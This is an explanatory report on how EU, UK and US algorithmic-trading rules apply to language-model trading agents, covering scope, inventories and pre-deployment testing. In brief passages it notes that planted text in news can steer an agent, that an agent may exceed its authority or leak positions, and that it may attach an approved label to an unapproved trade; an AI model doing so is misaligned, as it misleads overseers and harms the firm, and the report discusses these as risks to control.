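# Certifying language-model trading agents under European and US algorithmic trading rules

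## Background: the rules on trading algorithms and how a language-model agent works

In algorithmic trading, a computer program sets at least one part of an order, such as whether to send it, when, at what price or in what quantity. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a guide from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) for national supervisors of trading firms, describes professional trading without algorithms as an exception.

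The EU, the UK and the US all require firms to test, limit and monitor trading algorithms. The drafters of these rules had in mind software that always responds the same way to the same numbers. A language-model agent is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, which reads information and writes its next step as text. Other software turns some of that text into actions, such as looking up a price or sending an order. The agent can give different answers to the same question, so anyone who has to approve one for live trading is working with rules that only partly fit it.

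### Why trading algorithms have their own rules

On 6 May 2010, an algorithm began selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts at a pace tied to recent trading volume, regardless of price. US share prices then fell by several per cent and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traced much of the fall to that selling and to automated traders' reactions to it.

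A trading program can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. Other people in the market bear part of the losses from a firm's errors, so supervisors can't leave the precautions to its judgement alone. ESMA gives these shared losses as its reason for issuing guidance on erroneous orders. After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and the national supervisors reviewed how firms check orders before sending them. They found that most firms had such checks, but that practice varied considerably between firms and was not always robust.

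### Three meanings of "certification"

A firm that calls its trading agent "certified" may mean any of three quite different things.

In the EU, certification is a statement that a firm makes to a trading venue, meaning an exchange or similar market. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), which practitioners call RTS 7, requires venues to obtain this statement from their members. Before a member deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, it must certify that it has tested the algorithm to avoid creating or worsening disorderly trading, and must explain how it did the testing. Under the preamble to RTS 7, the declaration is a sufficient guarantee, and venues do not have to validate the testing method or its outcome. Venues must offer a simulator or dummy securities for testing, but members may test elsewhere. The certificate covers only the risk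 of disorderly trading, so a firm could truthfully sign one for an algorithm that trades in an orderly way but reliably loses its clients' money.

The US certificate concerns a firm's controls. The Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, applies to broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. A broker-dealer with access to a market must control the risk of every order placed through that access. Once a year, its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the firm has reviewed them. The certificate does not have to name any algorithms, so an agent that goes live in March can trade under a certificate from January. The firm keeps the certificate in its own records, and examiners can ask to see it.

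The UK and the US also require certification, or something close to it, for some of the people who work on trading algorithms. The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime requires firms to certify each year that staff in certain jobs are fit and proper, including those who approve the release of a trading algorithm or a material change to one. In the US, FINRA, the self-regulatory body for broker-dealers, requires the people mainly responsible for designing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy in shares, and those who supervise that work day to day, to register as securities traders and pass an exam. Agents make it harder to tell who these rules cover. Much of an agent's strategy may be in a page of plain English instructions, and whoever edits that page is arguably modifying the strategy, whatever their job title.

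Under all of these regimes, the firm decides whether to deploy a trading algorithm, and no regulator tests the algorithm and licenses it for use. The main EU rulebook for firms is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), or RTS 6. It says that a person designated by senior management must authorise each deployment, and that the firm remains fully responsible for testing even when it uses someone else's test environment.

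The nearest thing to an outside examination is conformance testing, which RTS 7 requires members to run on the venue's own facilities. It checks only whether the algorithm can submit, change and cancel orders, process the data feed and recover from a lost connection, so an agent with terrible judgement could easily pass. The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before release, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. ESMA notes that algorithmic trading is currently outside that class, although the EU reviews the list every year.

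### Which rules bind whom

Some of these rules also cover direct electronic access, in which a client sends orders to a venue under a member firm's trading code.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Stage at which it applies |
|---|---|---|
| MiFID II, Article 17 (EU directive) | Investment firms that trade by algorithm or provide direct electronic access; also some venue members that need no licence as investment firms | From before trading starts, when the firm notifies its supervisor, and throughout trading |
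| RTS 6 (EU) | The same firms, and firms that clear trades for others | Before release: testing, first limits, approval. Live: order checks, monitoring, emergency cancellation. Yearly: self-assessment and stress tests. Also at each material change |
| RTS 7 (EU) | Trading venues that allow algorithmic trading, and their members through the venues' conditions | When a member joins; before release or substantial update; live; yearly |
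| UK versions of RTS 6 and RTS 7 | UK investment firms and operators of UK trading venues | The same stages as in the EU |
| Market Access Rule (SEC Rule 15c3-5) | US broker-dealers that have market access or provide it to customers | Before each order reaches the market; yearly review and chief executive's certificate |
| FINRA supervision rules, chiefly Rule 3110 | US broker-dealers that are FINRA members, and their staff | Continuously, through a supervisory system and written procedures |
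| CFTC risk principles | US futures exchanges | Live, through exchange rules and order checks; after a significant disruption, when the exchange notifies the CFTC |

EU law regulates the trading firm directly and covers its algorithm from design to retirement. US rules apply mostly at the point where orders enter the market. If a hedge fund that is not a broker-dealer runs an agent, the Market Access Rule requires the fund's broker, not the fund, to control the orders. In futures, the CFTC's principles impose duties on the exchange. A US file on an agent may therefore cover order limits in detail but include little about how anyone tested the agent's behaviour.

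The UK kept the EU texts when it left the EU. The Financial Conduct Authority's Handbook defines *MiFID RTS 6* as the UK version of the EU regulation, and *Capacity and Resilience of Trading Venues*, a chapter of the UK's RTS 7, gives venues the same duty to collect certificates.

In a briefing, ESMA acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, and recommends that supervisors examine a firm's use of AI through the yearly self-assessment and the duty to have compliance staff who understand the algorithms. The briefing is not binding, and firms need not explain why they depart from it. The FINRA (2025) annual oversight report has a new chapter on generative AI but creates no new requirements, so a firm clearing an agent in 2026 must still work from the older binding rules.

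### One trade by an agent

A hypothetical agent at an EU investment firm trades 40 large European shares on two venues and runs on another company's model. It sends about 20 parent orders (whole intended trades) a day, each worth about €250,000, for a daily total of about €5 million. Over a year of 250 trading days, that makes about 5,000 parent orders worth about €1.25 billion. A single order of this size is small compared with the daily turnover of a large European share, so the agent would have to make repeated errors, or get a quantity badly wrong, to disrupt the wider market.

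Suppose a company on its list publishes better results than analysts expected, with the shares at €50. The firm's own software, which engineers often call a scaffold, starts the agent by assembling a long text. This text contains the agent's standing instructions, a description of each tool it may use, its current holdings, recent prices, the news item and some notes from earlier sessions. Markers show the model which parts are instructions. But the markers are also just text, so a sentence in a news item can still influence the model as an instruction would.

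The model then writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is a setting called temperature. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The lower the temperature, the more often it draws the most likely token. The text usually begins with reasoning, in this case perhaps that profits beat forecasts, that the price has barely moved and that the firm holds less of the share than its ceiling allows.

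To look up a fact, the model writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool and gives its inputs. The scaffold detects the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The agent might repeat this several times, fetching prices from both venues, then the firm's position record, then a second news report.

The agent places the order through another tool call. The order is to buy 5,000 shares at no more than €50.20, using an execution algorithm that spreads the purchase over two hours. Ordinary software then processes it. The order system applies the firm's pre-trade controls, which automatically check things such as price and size. If the order passes, the execution algorithm splits it into smaller child orders and sends these to the venues. The agent receives reports of completed trades as text and can then cancel or amend what remains.

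The model itself retains nothing afterwards, because trading does not change the numbers inside it. The agent carries information from one day to the next only through notes that the scaffold saves and feeds back to the model. If the agent wrongly records that good results in this sector lift prices for a week, that note can distort its trading over the following days, even though nobody has changed the code.

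The model can act on the market only through software that the firm can write, read and test in the usual way. Many of the controls that still work on agents depend on this.

### What differs from a conventional algorithm

RTS 6 distinguishes algorithms that decide what to buy or sell from algorithms that execute the decision. In the trade above, the agent made the decision and a conventional program executed it. The simplest such program divides the parent order evenly over time. With 5,000 shares and 24 five-minute intervals, it sends about 208 shares in each. A slightly more sophisticated program follows the market's usual trading pattern. If an interval usually accounts for a fraction v of the period's volume, the program sends 5,000 × v shares in that interval. Either program will send the same orders if it is given the same data again. Some versions vary their timing at random to make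 their orders harder for other traders to detect, but the firm can save the random seed and replay the day exactly.

FINRA defines agents as systems that plan and act towards goals "without predefined rules or logic programming". The way they work gives them four properties that cause most of the difficulty in applying the rules.

The agent's output can vary even when its input doesn't. If it responds to a particular piece of news by buying 90% of the time and waiting 10% of the time, two runs on identical information would disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, so the firm learns little from a single successful test. If all 5,000 of the year's decisions were like this, the agent would wait in about 500 of them. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw but does not guarantee identical answers, because suppliers' servers process many requests together, and tiny rounding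 differences can change a close choice.

A language-model agent's inputs are open-ended. An execution algorithm takes a known list of fields, nearly all of them numbers, and a tester can at least write down the range of each. An agent can read a results statement, a rumour or a web page written to mislead it, and nobody can list all such texts in advance. RTS 6 requires firms to have a testing method which ensures that an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", and this is much harder to ensure when the inputs can include any text.

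An execution algorithm can do harm only through its orders. The example agent has an order system too, but it also has a database and perhaps email, and it chooses which to use and in what sequence. It could send a sensible order and then disclose the firm's position to an outsider. FINRA warns that agents may exceed the authority their users meant to give them and may disclose sensitive data. It adds that long chains of steps make an outcome hard to trace.

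Firms have bought execution algorithms from outside suppliers for years. Under RTS 6, they remain fully responsible for the software they buy and must have "sufficient knowledge" of it. The seller of an ordinary algorithm can explain its logic, but the company that trains a language model cannot set out, as a list of rules, why the model prefers one answer to another. That company may also withdraw or replace the version that the firm tested.

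Language-model agents share some features with earlier trading algorithms. Trading programs that learn from data already vary in ways their builders did not specify, and ESMA counts machine-learning strategies among its ordinary examples of algorithmic trading. ESMA also lists retraining a learning component and replacing an outside provider among the changes that should make a firm consider retesting. Supervisors have dealt with parts of this problem before, but a language-model agent combines them all in a system that can also send email.

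### Professional use by late 2026

Professional trading desks used AI widely in 2026 but let little of it trade on its own. InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* reports a survey of 131 managers by Mercer, an investment consultancy, from February and March 2026. It found that 55% used AI in the investment process of at least one strategy and another 27% were running pilots. Most described its role as operational, with 73% using it for automation or as a "co-pilot", and few gave it real autonomy. The 55% is a broad measure, since it would include a manager whose only AI tool speeds up an analyst's work in a single strategy. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, November 2026) reported a similar split, with generative AI in production at nearly half of the firms surveyed.

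Desks that did use agents tended to have them assist traders. A-Team Insight, a financial-technology publication, describes a layered arrangement in which fast, predictable engines execute trades, learning systems tune those engines within set limits, and an agent on top provides context, flags risks and helps traders launch and supervise strategies. The agent's recommendations stay under human control, and it does much less than the example agent.

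*Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) found traders confident on 20 November that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. WatersTechnology's *Adoption with caution* reports a consensus among institutions that fully autonomous behaviour was "nowhere near production-ready", partly because of risk and governance. Eden Simmer, head of global equity trading at the asset manager Pimco, told a panel that in very volatile markets "you shut the machine off and you go to the human", according to The TRADE's *Human traders remain relevant in an AI-driven world, experts say*. Traders have an interest in saying this, but the objections are mostly about trust and control, and more capable models will not remove those concerns by themselves.

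*AI could shrink trader roles*, a 2026 article, quotes an employer of traders who wondered whether a desk might replace ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager. Executives at DekaBank and BNPP AM named hedging, risk position management and bond markets as likely places to start. Across financial services, 81% of industry respondents to Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) expected agentic AI to be "meaningfully achieved" by 2030. In crypto, the head of the analytics company Nansen told Ang (2026), in *Who's trading your crypto?*, that trading through agents would be the norm by 2028.

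These forecasts deserve some caution, partly because people use "agent" to mean very different things. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise taking banks' claims of AI adoption "with a pinch of salt" because there is no clear definition or way to measure returns. Evidence from the desks suggests that an agent sending 20 orders a day on its own decision was well ahead of normal practice in late 2026, and that a firm asked to approve one would have found few precedents to follow.

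## Deciding whether an agent falls under the rules

Before testing an agent, a firm has to work out whether the trading rules cover it. In the EU, this depends on what the software decides about an order, while in the US it depends mostly on who has access to the market.

### The EU definition

Under MiFID II, trading is algorithmic if a computer program sets even one of the "individual parameters of orders" with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include an order's timing, price and quantity, and how it is managed after submission. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to a venue, confirm them or process completed trades.

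In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA took the position that a firm can be trading with "limited or no human intervention" even if its traders approve every order. It expected some firms to argue that this approval means they do not trade by algorithm, and replied that approval does not change the fact that an algorithm set the price or the quantity. On this view, human involvement takes a system out of scope only if people determine all of the trading parameters.

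The briefing is not binding, but Article 18 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, which ESMA cites, supports the same conclusion. It treats human intervention as limited if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders "according to pre-determined parameters". Human intervention can therefore count as limited even if a trader makes the final click.

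Those last words are hard to apply to language-model agents. A conventional program might buy when a price crosses a threshold written in its code, whereas an agent that weighs a news report in prose may have no threshold. A firm would be unwise to rely on the argument that its agent therefore falls outside the definition, because that reading would exempt the least predictable software from the rules. The example agent also works within parameters that the firm fixed beforehand, such as its list of 40 shares and its ceiling on each holding.

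ESMA (2017) confirmed that software that only tells a trader about an opportunity is outside the definition, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either. Many desks will fail that condition, because ESMA (2022) counts slicing an order before execution as algorithmic trading, along with automatically redirecting an unexecuted part to another venue. It expects firms to flag such orders as algorithmic. When the example agent buys 5,000 shares, a conventional program spreads the purchase over two hours. The firm would be trading by algorithm even if a person had made the whole decision, so it has to comply with RTS 6. It still has to decide whether the agent is one of the algorithms it must test and control.

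A simple agent can still fall under the rules, because the definition in the briefing has no minimum level of complexity. ESMA (2016) used to have a separate answer confirming that a program with only a few processes could count. ESMA deleted that answer in October 2026, but the deletion does not change the result. It was part of a clean-up of guidance that ESMA considered outdated or had covered elsewhere, according to EconoTimes' *ESMA Revises EU Market Guidance as It Removes Obsolete Q&As* (2026).

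### Algorithms that only make investment decisions

RTS 6 has a narrower exemption for algorithms that choose what to buy or sell but take no part in execution. Article 5(6) limits several release duties to "trading algorithms leading to order execution". For other algorithms, no designated person needs to authorise the release, and the firm's testing method need not ensure that the algorithm avoids unintended behaviour or works in stressed markets. The firm must still have a clear method for developing and testing the algorithm and record material changes to the software.

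The phrase in Article 5(6) is vague on its own, since almost every decision to buy is meant to lead to an execution. The European Commission explained in the preamble that only "pure investment decision algorithms" are exempt from the testing requirements, and only if people execute the resulting orders by non-automated means. A trader who phones the order to a broker would meet this condition. The example agent does not, because it sends its orders to an execution program.

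The exemption also removes fewer obligations than the one for software that only informs. A pure investment decision algorithm still counts as algorithmic trading if it generates orders, so the firm must include it in the yearly self-assessment, and the firm's compliance staff must understand in general terms how it works.

### Four ways of using an agent

The table compares the result for an EU investment firm with the result for a US broker-dealer that has direct access to an exchange.

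| Set-up | EU investment firm | US broker-dealer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes a research note, and a trader decides on the order | The agent is outside the rules if it sets no parameter of an order. The trade is still algorithmic if a program executes it | The Market Access Rule covers the trader's order. FINRA's definition of an algorithmic strategy leaves the agent out |
| The agent drafts an order, and a trader clicks to send it | In scope. Some release duties fall away if people then execute the order by hand | The Market Access Rule covers the order. FINRA's definition may cover the agent |
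| The agent sets the size and timing and sends the order itself | In scope, with all the release duties | The Market Access Rule covers the order. FINRA's definition covers the agent |
| The agent writes code that then trades without it | The code is in scope. The agent is a development tool unless it goes on adjusting the code | The Market Access Rule covers the code's orders. FINRA's definition covers the code |

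The result under the Market Access Rule is the same in all four cases because the rule has no test for algorithms. It depends only on access to a market, which can be an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private market that matches orders). An order that a trader types by hand needs the same kind of controls as one that an agent sends. Under this rule, US firms therefore don't have to argue about clicks and human intervention or decide whether an agent is a trading algorithm, so a firm could comply without having a list of its agents.

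FINRA considers how an order came about when it decides who must register as a securities trader. Regulatory Notice 16-21, its 2016 guidance on that duty, defines an algorithmic trading strategy as an automated system that generates or routes orders and related messages. The definition excludes systems that only route complete orders and systems that produce trading ideas but cannot turn them into orders in the market.

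US futures law has no general definition of algorithmic trading either. The CFTC proposed one in 2015 as part of Regulation Automated Trading, but withdrew the proposal in 2020. The risk principles it adopted instead apply to electronic trading on an exchange, whether a person or a program chose the order.

If an agent writes a research note reporting that a company's profits beat forecasts and its shares have barely moved, it is clearly informing the trader. But if it recommends buying 5,000 shares at up to €50.20 before eleven o'clock, and the trader copies that quantity, price and time into the order system, it is hard to argue that a person determined them. ESMA does not address this case directly, so a firm should look at how often its traders change the agent's suggestions. If the agent makes 5,000 such suggestions in a year and the traders change 2,000, they are evidently making their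 own decisions. If they change only 50, or 1%, a supervisor could reasonably conclude that the agent sets the orders. A firm that wants to keep its agent outside the rules would do better to keep order figures out of the notes.

An agent that writes a note on a share may also fall under the rules if another program converts its opinion into orders, because the agent is then a source of trading signals. ESMA includes signal-based activities in algorithmic trading, even when they take no direct part in execution, if they influence how an algorithm sets an order's parameters.

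A cautious firm will probably be most tempted to have the agent draft each order and a trader approve it with a click. Under EU rules, the click makes little difference to whether the rules apply, because the agent still chose the share, price limit and quantity. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a law firm's commentary, warns that even basic automated processing could fall within scope despite a person authorising each order. The trader's approval may still be a useful safeguard, but the firm can't use it to put off testing.

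In the US, it is unclear whether the person responsible for an agent must register if the agent drafts complete orders but cannot send them. Such an agent falls somewhere between a tool that only generates trading ideas, which FINRA excludes, and an automated system that generates orders, and a firm could defend either reading. Since a small software change would let the agent send orders without a person's click, registering the responsible person from the start seems sensible.

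The example agent sends its own orders, so it clearly falls under RTS 6. It is not a high-frequency trader, so the extra record-keeping duties for those traders do not apply. If the execution program splits each of the 20 parent orders into 24 child orders, the firm sends 480 child orders a day, or about one a minute over an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day. The EU's message-rate threshold for high-frequency trading is an average of at least two messages a second in a single instrument, or four a second across a venue. Cancellations and amendments also count as messages, but they would not bring the agent close to either rate.

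When an agent writes trading code, the trading algorithm is that code. If the code contains no language model, it may well respond to the same data in the same way each time, and the firm can test it much as it would test a human programmer's work. The agent sets no order parameters while the code is running, so it resembles a developer more than a trader. RTS 6 still requires the firm to record "the person that has made the change" whenever it materially alters the software. The firm needs to name an employee in that record and note the agent's part beside the name. FINRA's registration duty also applies to people, so a US firm has to decide which employee is mainly responsible for a strategy that an agent designed.

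This set-up can easily turn into the previous one. Suppose the agent reviews the code every hour and changes its price limits in response to the news. ESMA's list of activities that can determine trading parameters includes adjusting trading behaviour to measures of risk. An agent that does this is taking part in the trading, and each rewrite may also be a material change that requires new testing and approval.

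### Who escapes

The EU definition is broad, but the resulting duties apply only to certain traders. MiFID II exempts investment funds, pension funds and their managers from most of its rules. Article 1(5) still applies the algorithmic trading duties to those that are members or participants of a regulated market or a multilateral trading facility, another type of trading venue. A fund manager that is neither an investment firm nor a venue member could therefore run the example agent without complying with RTS 6 itself. Its broker would have duties for the orders it executes, and a firm that gave the manager direct electronic access would be responsible for the manager's compliance.

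The rules are less clear for investment firms that trade through brokers. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, another law firm's commentary, notes that the requirements concern controls on orders submitted to trading venues, and that many asset managers and similar firms have neither a direct connection to a venue nor direct electronic access. According to ESMA, when one firm generates orders by algorithm and another executes them, the executing firm is responsible for complying with RTS 6. If both trade by algorithm, both are subject to it. CMS finds it unclear how this would work in practice.

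ESMA (2016) concluded that a firm does not trade by algorithm if it merely passes a client's order to another firm that does, provided the first firm performs no algorithmic trading activity of its own. A firm whose agent has chosen the share and the quantity is doing more than passing on an order, so it should not rely on this conclusion.

Some agents fall outside the rules because of what they trade. MiFID II covers financial instruments, which many crypto tokens are not, and CMS notes that algorithmic trading in wholesale energy products may come under a separate EU regime. A private individual who runs an agent on a personal brokerage account is generally not an investment firm, although the broker has its own duties.

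An investment firm that is not subject to RTS 6 still needs order checks. ESMA derives this from the general duties in MiFID II to manage risk and keep services running, and regards the pre-trade controls in RTS 6 as best practice even for firms that use no algorithms. Classifying an agent as a research tool may therefore save a firm less work than it expects.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies alongside the trading rules. As quoted by Macfarlanes, its definition of an AI system covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as recommendations or decisions. A language-model agent easily meets this definition, but a program that divides an order into equal slices probably does not. The two parts of the example firm's trading may therefore have different status under the Act.

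Algorithmic trading is outside the Act's high-risk class, which carries the heaviest duties. According to CMS, the financial uses in that class are creditworthiness assessment and credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. These decisions can deny someone a loan or insurance cover. The high-risk list concerns harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A bad share order mainly threatens the firm's money and the orderliness of the market, which MiFID II addresses.

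Classification depends on the intended use, so a firm can't classify a general-purpose agent once for every use. If a bank also used the example agent to assess individuals for loans, that use could be high-risk even though the trading was not.

The European Commission's yearly review of the high-risk list could in principle add trading. CMS think that this would materially affect competitiveness and go against regulators' recent preference for existing financial rules. Article 7 of the Act also lets the Commission add a use on its own only if the use belongs to an area already on the list and poses a comparable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A firm trading shares with its own money does not obviously belong to any of those areas, so EU legislators would probably have to amend the Act to include it. The amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, in the Digital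 Omnibus package, would mostly delay and simplify existing duties and would not add trading to the list. Because the Act is still changing, a firm's file should record which version the firm checked and when.

Some transparency duties may apply even if the agent is not classed as high-risk. Article 50 covers systems intended to interact directly with people, who must be told that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. An agent that only calls the firm's databases and order system has no such contact with outsiders. If it can also negotiate a bond price with a human dealer by chat or email, the duty probably applies. The duty falls on the system's provider, which is usually the firm itself if it builds the agent for its own use, even if another company trained the model.

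### What to enter in the inventory

Once a firm decides that its agent is in scope, it must identify what to test. ESMA defines an algorithm as a "computerised set of instructions or rules" that sets at least one part of an order by itself. A strategy is decision logic that uses one or more algorithms to pursue a defined trading objective. Algorithms must be testable and controllable. A strategy must be testable, produce observable trading behaviour and be distinguishable from the firm's other strategies.

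A conventional trading algorithm is code that the firm can point to in a file. No single part of the example agent fits the definition as neatly. The model is general-purpose and has no trading objective until the firm gives it instructions, and the instructions do nothing without the model. The choice of order depends on both, along with the tools, the saved notes and the scaffold that assembles the text. It is therefore sensible to treat the whole combination as the algorithm. An entry that gives only the model's name would omit the other parts that determine the order.

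Counting strategies is harder. Suppose the agent's instructions are a single paragraph: buy shares after good results if the price has not yet reacted, reduce holdings when the news worsens, and exploit price differences between its two venues. The first two instructions can reasonably count as one strategy, because both serve the objective of trading on company news. The third is arbitrage, which ESMA gives as an example of a trading objective in its own right, so the paragraph contains two strategies.

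ESMA warns against defining strategies too broadly or too narrowly. If a firm entered "AI trading" as a single strategy, it would combine activities that need different tests. If it counted each of the 40 shares separately on each of the two venues, it would have 80 strategies, and a supervisor would struggle to compare them or trace a problem to any one of them.

Even a careful reading of an agent's instructions may give the wrong number of strategies, because the agent can adopt one that nobody wrote down. For example, an agent whose instructions don't mention price differences might still notice one and start trading on it. The firm's inventory would then list one strategy while the agent was trading two. The firm can reduce this risk by giving the agent a single narrow objective and running a separate agent, with its own identifier, for each other objective. It can also require the agent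 to label each order with an approved objective, and have staff compare a sample of the labels with the trades. The labels alone are weak evidence, because the model generates them like any other text and may attach an approved label to an unapproved trade.

A useful inventory entry for the example agent would give:

- the objective, the 40 shares and the two venues
- the exact model version, its settings and its supplier
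- the full text of the instructions and the versions of the scaffold and tools
- the notes that the agent carries from one session to the next, or where the firm stores them
- the execution program that receives its orders, with a separate entry for that program
- the employee responsible for the agent, and the identifier that links each order to it

The identifier helps a firm cancel the right orders in an emergency. According to the European Commission's preamble to RTS 6, a firm can withdraw orders effectively only if it always knows which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each one. If two agents share an identifier and one malfunctions, the firm may have to cancel the orders of both.

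## Testing an agent before it trades

After entering its agent in the inventory, a firm has to test the model, instructions, tools and notes together. The EU rules prescribe several kinds of test, all suited to conventional software. A firm can run all of them on an agent, but it learns less from a pass than it would with a fixed program.

### The tests that the rules require

Article 5 of RTS 6 covers the firm's general method. Before a firm releases or substantially updates an algorithm, it must have a clearly defined way of developing and testing it, with people and resources assigned to the work. The method must ensure that the algorithm:

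- does not behave in an unintended manner
- complies with the firm's own obligations under RTS 6
- complies with the rules and systems of the trading venues
- does not contribute to disorderly trading, keeps working effectively in stressed markets, and lets the firm switch it off if necessary

A firm can nearly ensure all this for a program that divides 5,000 shares into 24 equal parts, because an engineer can read the code and work out how it will handle inputs that nobody has tested. With a language-model agent, tests only give evidence about how often it goes wrong.

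Article 6 of the European Commission's rules requires conformance testing, which checks that an algorithm exchanges messages properly with the venue. The firm must repeat the test before each material update and whenever the venue materially changes its own systems. In the example, a conventional execution program exchanges all the messages, so the test covers that program and barely tests the agent. If the firm rewrites the agent's instructions, it may have to rerun the test even though the messages look the same. Under RTS 7, the venue reports the results only to the member.

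Article 7 requires a test environment separate from live trading for three of the four testing aims, all except compliance with the venue's rules and systems. The definition of the live environment includes market data, risk controls and any databases that the trading depends on. An agent's model usually runs on the supplier's servers, which handle both test and live requests, so the firm can't fully separate the model. It can separate the agent's tools, which matters more because an agent under test with a working email tool could send real emails, and one that saves its notes in the live store could influence the next morning's trading. The firm therefore needs a dummy version of every tool.

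A firm may use someone else's test environment. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at ten firms that trade with their own money. Most tested their own algorithms in their own simulators, but those using a third party's algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation tests. The firm in our example could not rely on its model supplier's tests in this way, because the supplier has tested the model in general but has never seen the firm's instructions, tools or list of shares.

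Article 10 requires stress tests as part of the yearly self-assessment, not before launch. The firm must show that its systems can withstand twice the highest number of messages, and twice the highest trading volume, of the previous six months. If the example agent were the firm's only algorithm and its busiest day had 30 parent orders, the firm would have sent 720 child orders that day and would test with 1,440. Ordinary order software can easily handle that. The model is more likely to respond slowly, for example when a dozen companies publish results at eight in the morning and the supplier's servers are busy. A useful test would measure how old the agent's prices are by the time its order arrives.

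ESMA accepts that stress-testing the full cycle, from generating an order to processing the completed trade, is harder than stress-testing message volume, and asks for a reasonable level of assurance. But even a perfect capacity test doesn't show whether the agent decides sensibly in a crash. The fourth aim of Article 5 requires firms to check that before launch. The FCA found that some firms do so with invented scenarios, some with replays of past crises and some with both. It also found that some firms' simulations lacked sophistication or covered too few market conditions.

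The firm then gives the venue its certificate under Article 10 of RTS 7. Any simulator the venue offers must reproduce live conditions, including disorderly ones, as realistically as possible. But a simulated order book doesn't include news. In a real crash, the example agent would be reading reports about it, so the firm has to write reports for the simulated crash and time them to match the prices.

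The closest US counterpart is guidance in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09*. It reminds firms that they must have procedures for reviewing and testing their trading algorithms, and suggests what these might include. Firms should consider having people other than the developers run the tests, keeping significant tests separate from live trading, and recording test results and fixes to significant defects. FINRA based most of the suggestions on faults its staff had found in particular investigations. It warns that following them would not necessarily satisfy a firm's duties.

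FINRA also suggests keeping a basic description of each strategy so that supervisors can understand its purpose without first reading the code. An agent's plain-English instructions resemble such a description, but they cover only what the firm wants the agent to do, and testing is the only way to find out how it behaves.

### Backtests and what the model has already read

A backtest runs a strategy on past data to see how it would have performed. The result is meaningful only if each simulated trade uses no later information. A firm can enforce this for the data it supplies, but the model's training text may describe what happened next. If the agent buys a share the day before the company reports good results, it may be drawing on an article about those results, a problem researchers call look-ahead bias.

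*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measures how recent models' financial knowledge is. It tests ten models, without giving them any documents, on 9,000 multiple-choice questions about facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026, with 200 questions for each month. It then identifies the month in which each model's accuracy fell to a lower level. That month was June 2026 for both of the OpenAI models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, although their stated knowledge cutoffs are 30 April and 16 February respectively. The Sol estimate is less certain, because it ranged from March to June when the researchers resampled the questions. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Claude Haiku models, the measured month matched the supplier's stated cutoff. A firm would do better to measure its own model's cutoff than to copy it from the documentation.

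Li and colleagues also asked four models to recall the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large US companies. They counted an answer as correct if it was within five cents or 10% of the true figure, whichever was larger. GPT-5.6 Sol was correct 87% of the time for results published before its knowledge began to decline and 31% of the time for those published after the decline had levelled off. An older model used as a control also did somewhat worse on the later results, and adjusting for that left a drop of about 47 percentage points instead of 56. The example agent trades on company results, so this kind of memory would make its backtest look better than it should.

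The effect varied by task. Relative to the control, the four models became worse on average at ranking US shares and funds by expected return, but showed no clear change in ranking Chinese ones. Their errors in forecasting earnings from documents available at the time also did not change significantly relative to the control. The ranking tests had only three later months for three of the four models, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

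*DatedGPT* (2026) measured how look-ahead affects simulated profits by comparing language models trained only on text from before the test period with versions also trained on later text. With look-ahead, the average return of one model's portfolio rose from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Its Sharpe ratio, which compares return with risk, rose from 3.20 to 3.65. Another model showed the same pattern, but one that forecast poorly either way did not. Returns inflated by about a sixth could make a weak strategy look worth trading.

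*DatedGPT* keeps later information out of backtests by training a separate model from scratch for each cutoff date, on about 100 billion tokens of text. But a firm can't retrain its supplier's commercial model this way, and a small substitute may make quite different decisions.

Firms can also hide share names and dates from the model, which *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, describes as making it trade "blindfolded". This suits a model that works from price histories. But the example agent reads results statements, where the exact sales figures may identify the company anyway. It also needs the company's name to search for news, so a firm that hid the names would be testing a different agent from the one it plans to use.

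A firm can also measure what the model remembers. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) builds a portfolio entirely from the currency returns the model recalls, and uses it as a benchmark for the model's forecasts. The example firm could ask the model how each of the 40 shares moved after past results, without giving it any documents. If trading on those answers earns about as much as the backtest did, the backtest is poor evidence of skill.

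*Profit Mirage* (2025) proposes a counterfactual method for trading agents. A simple version would change a results statement so that profits miss forecasts instead of beating them. If the agent still buys, something other than the statement is driving its decision.

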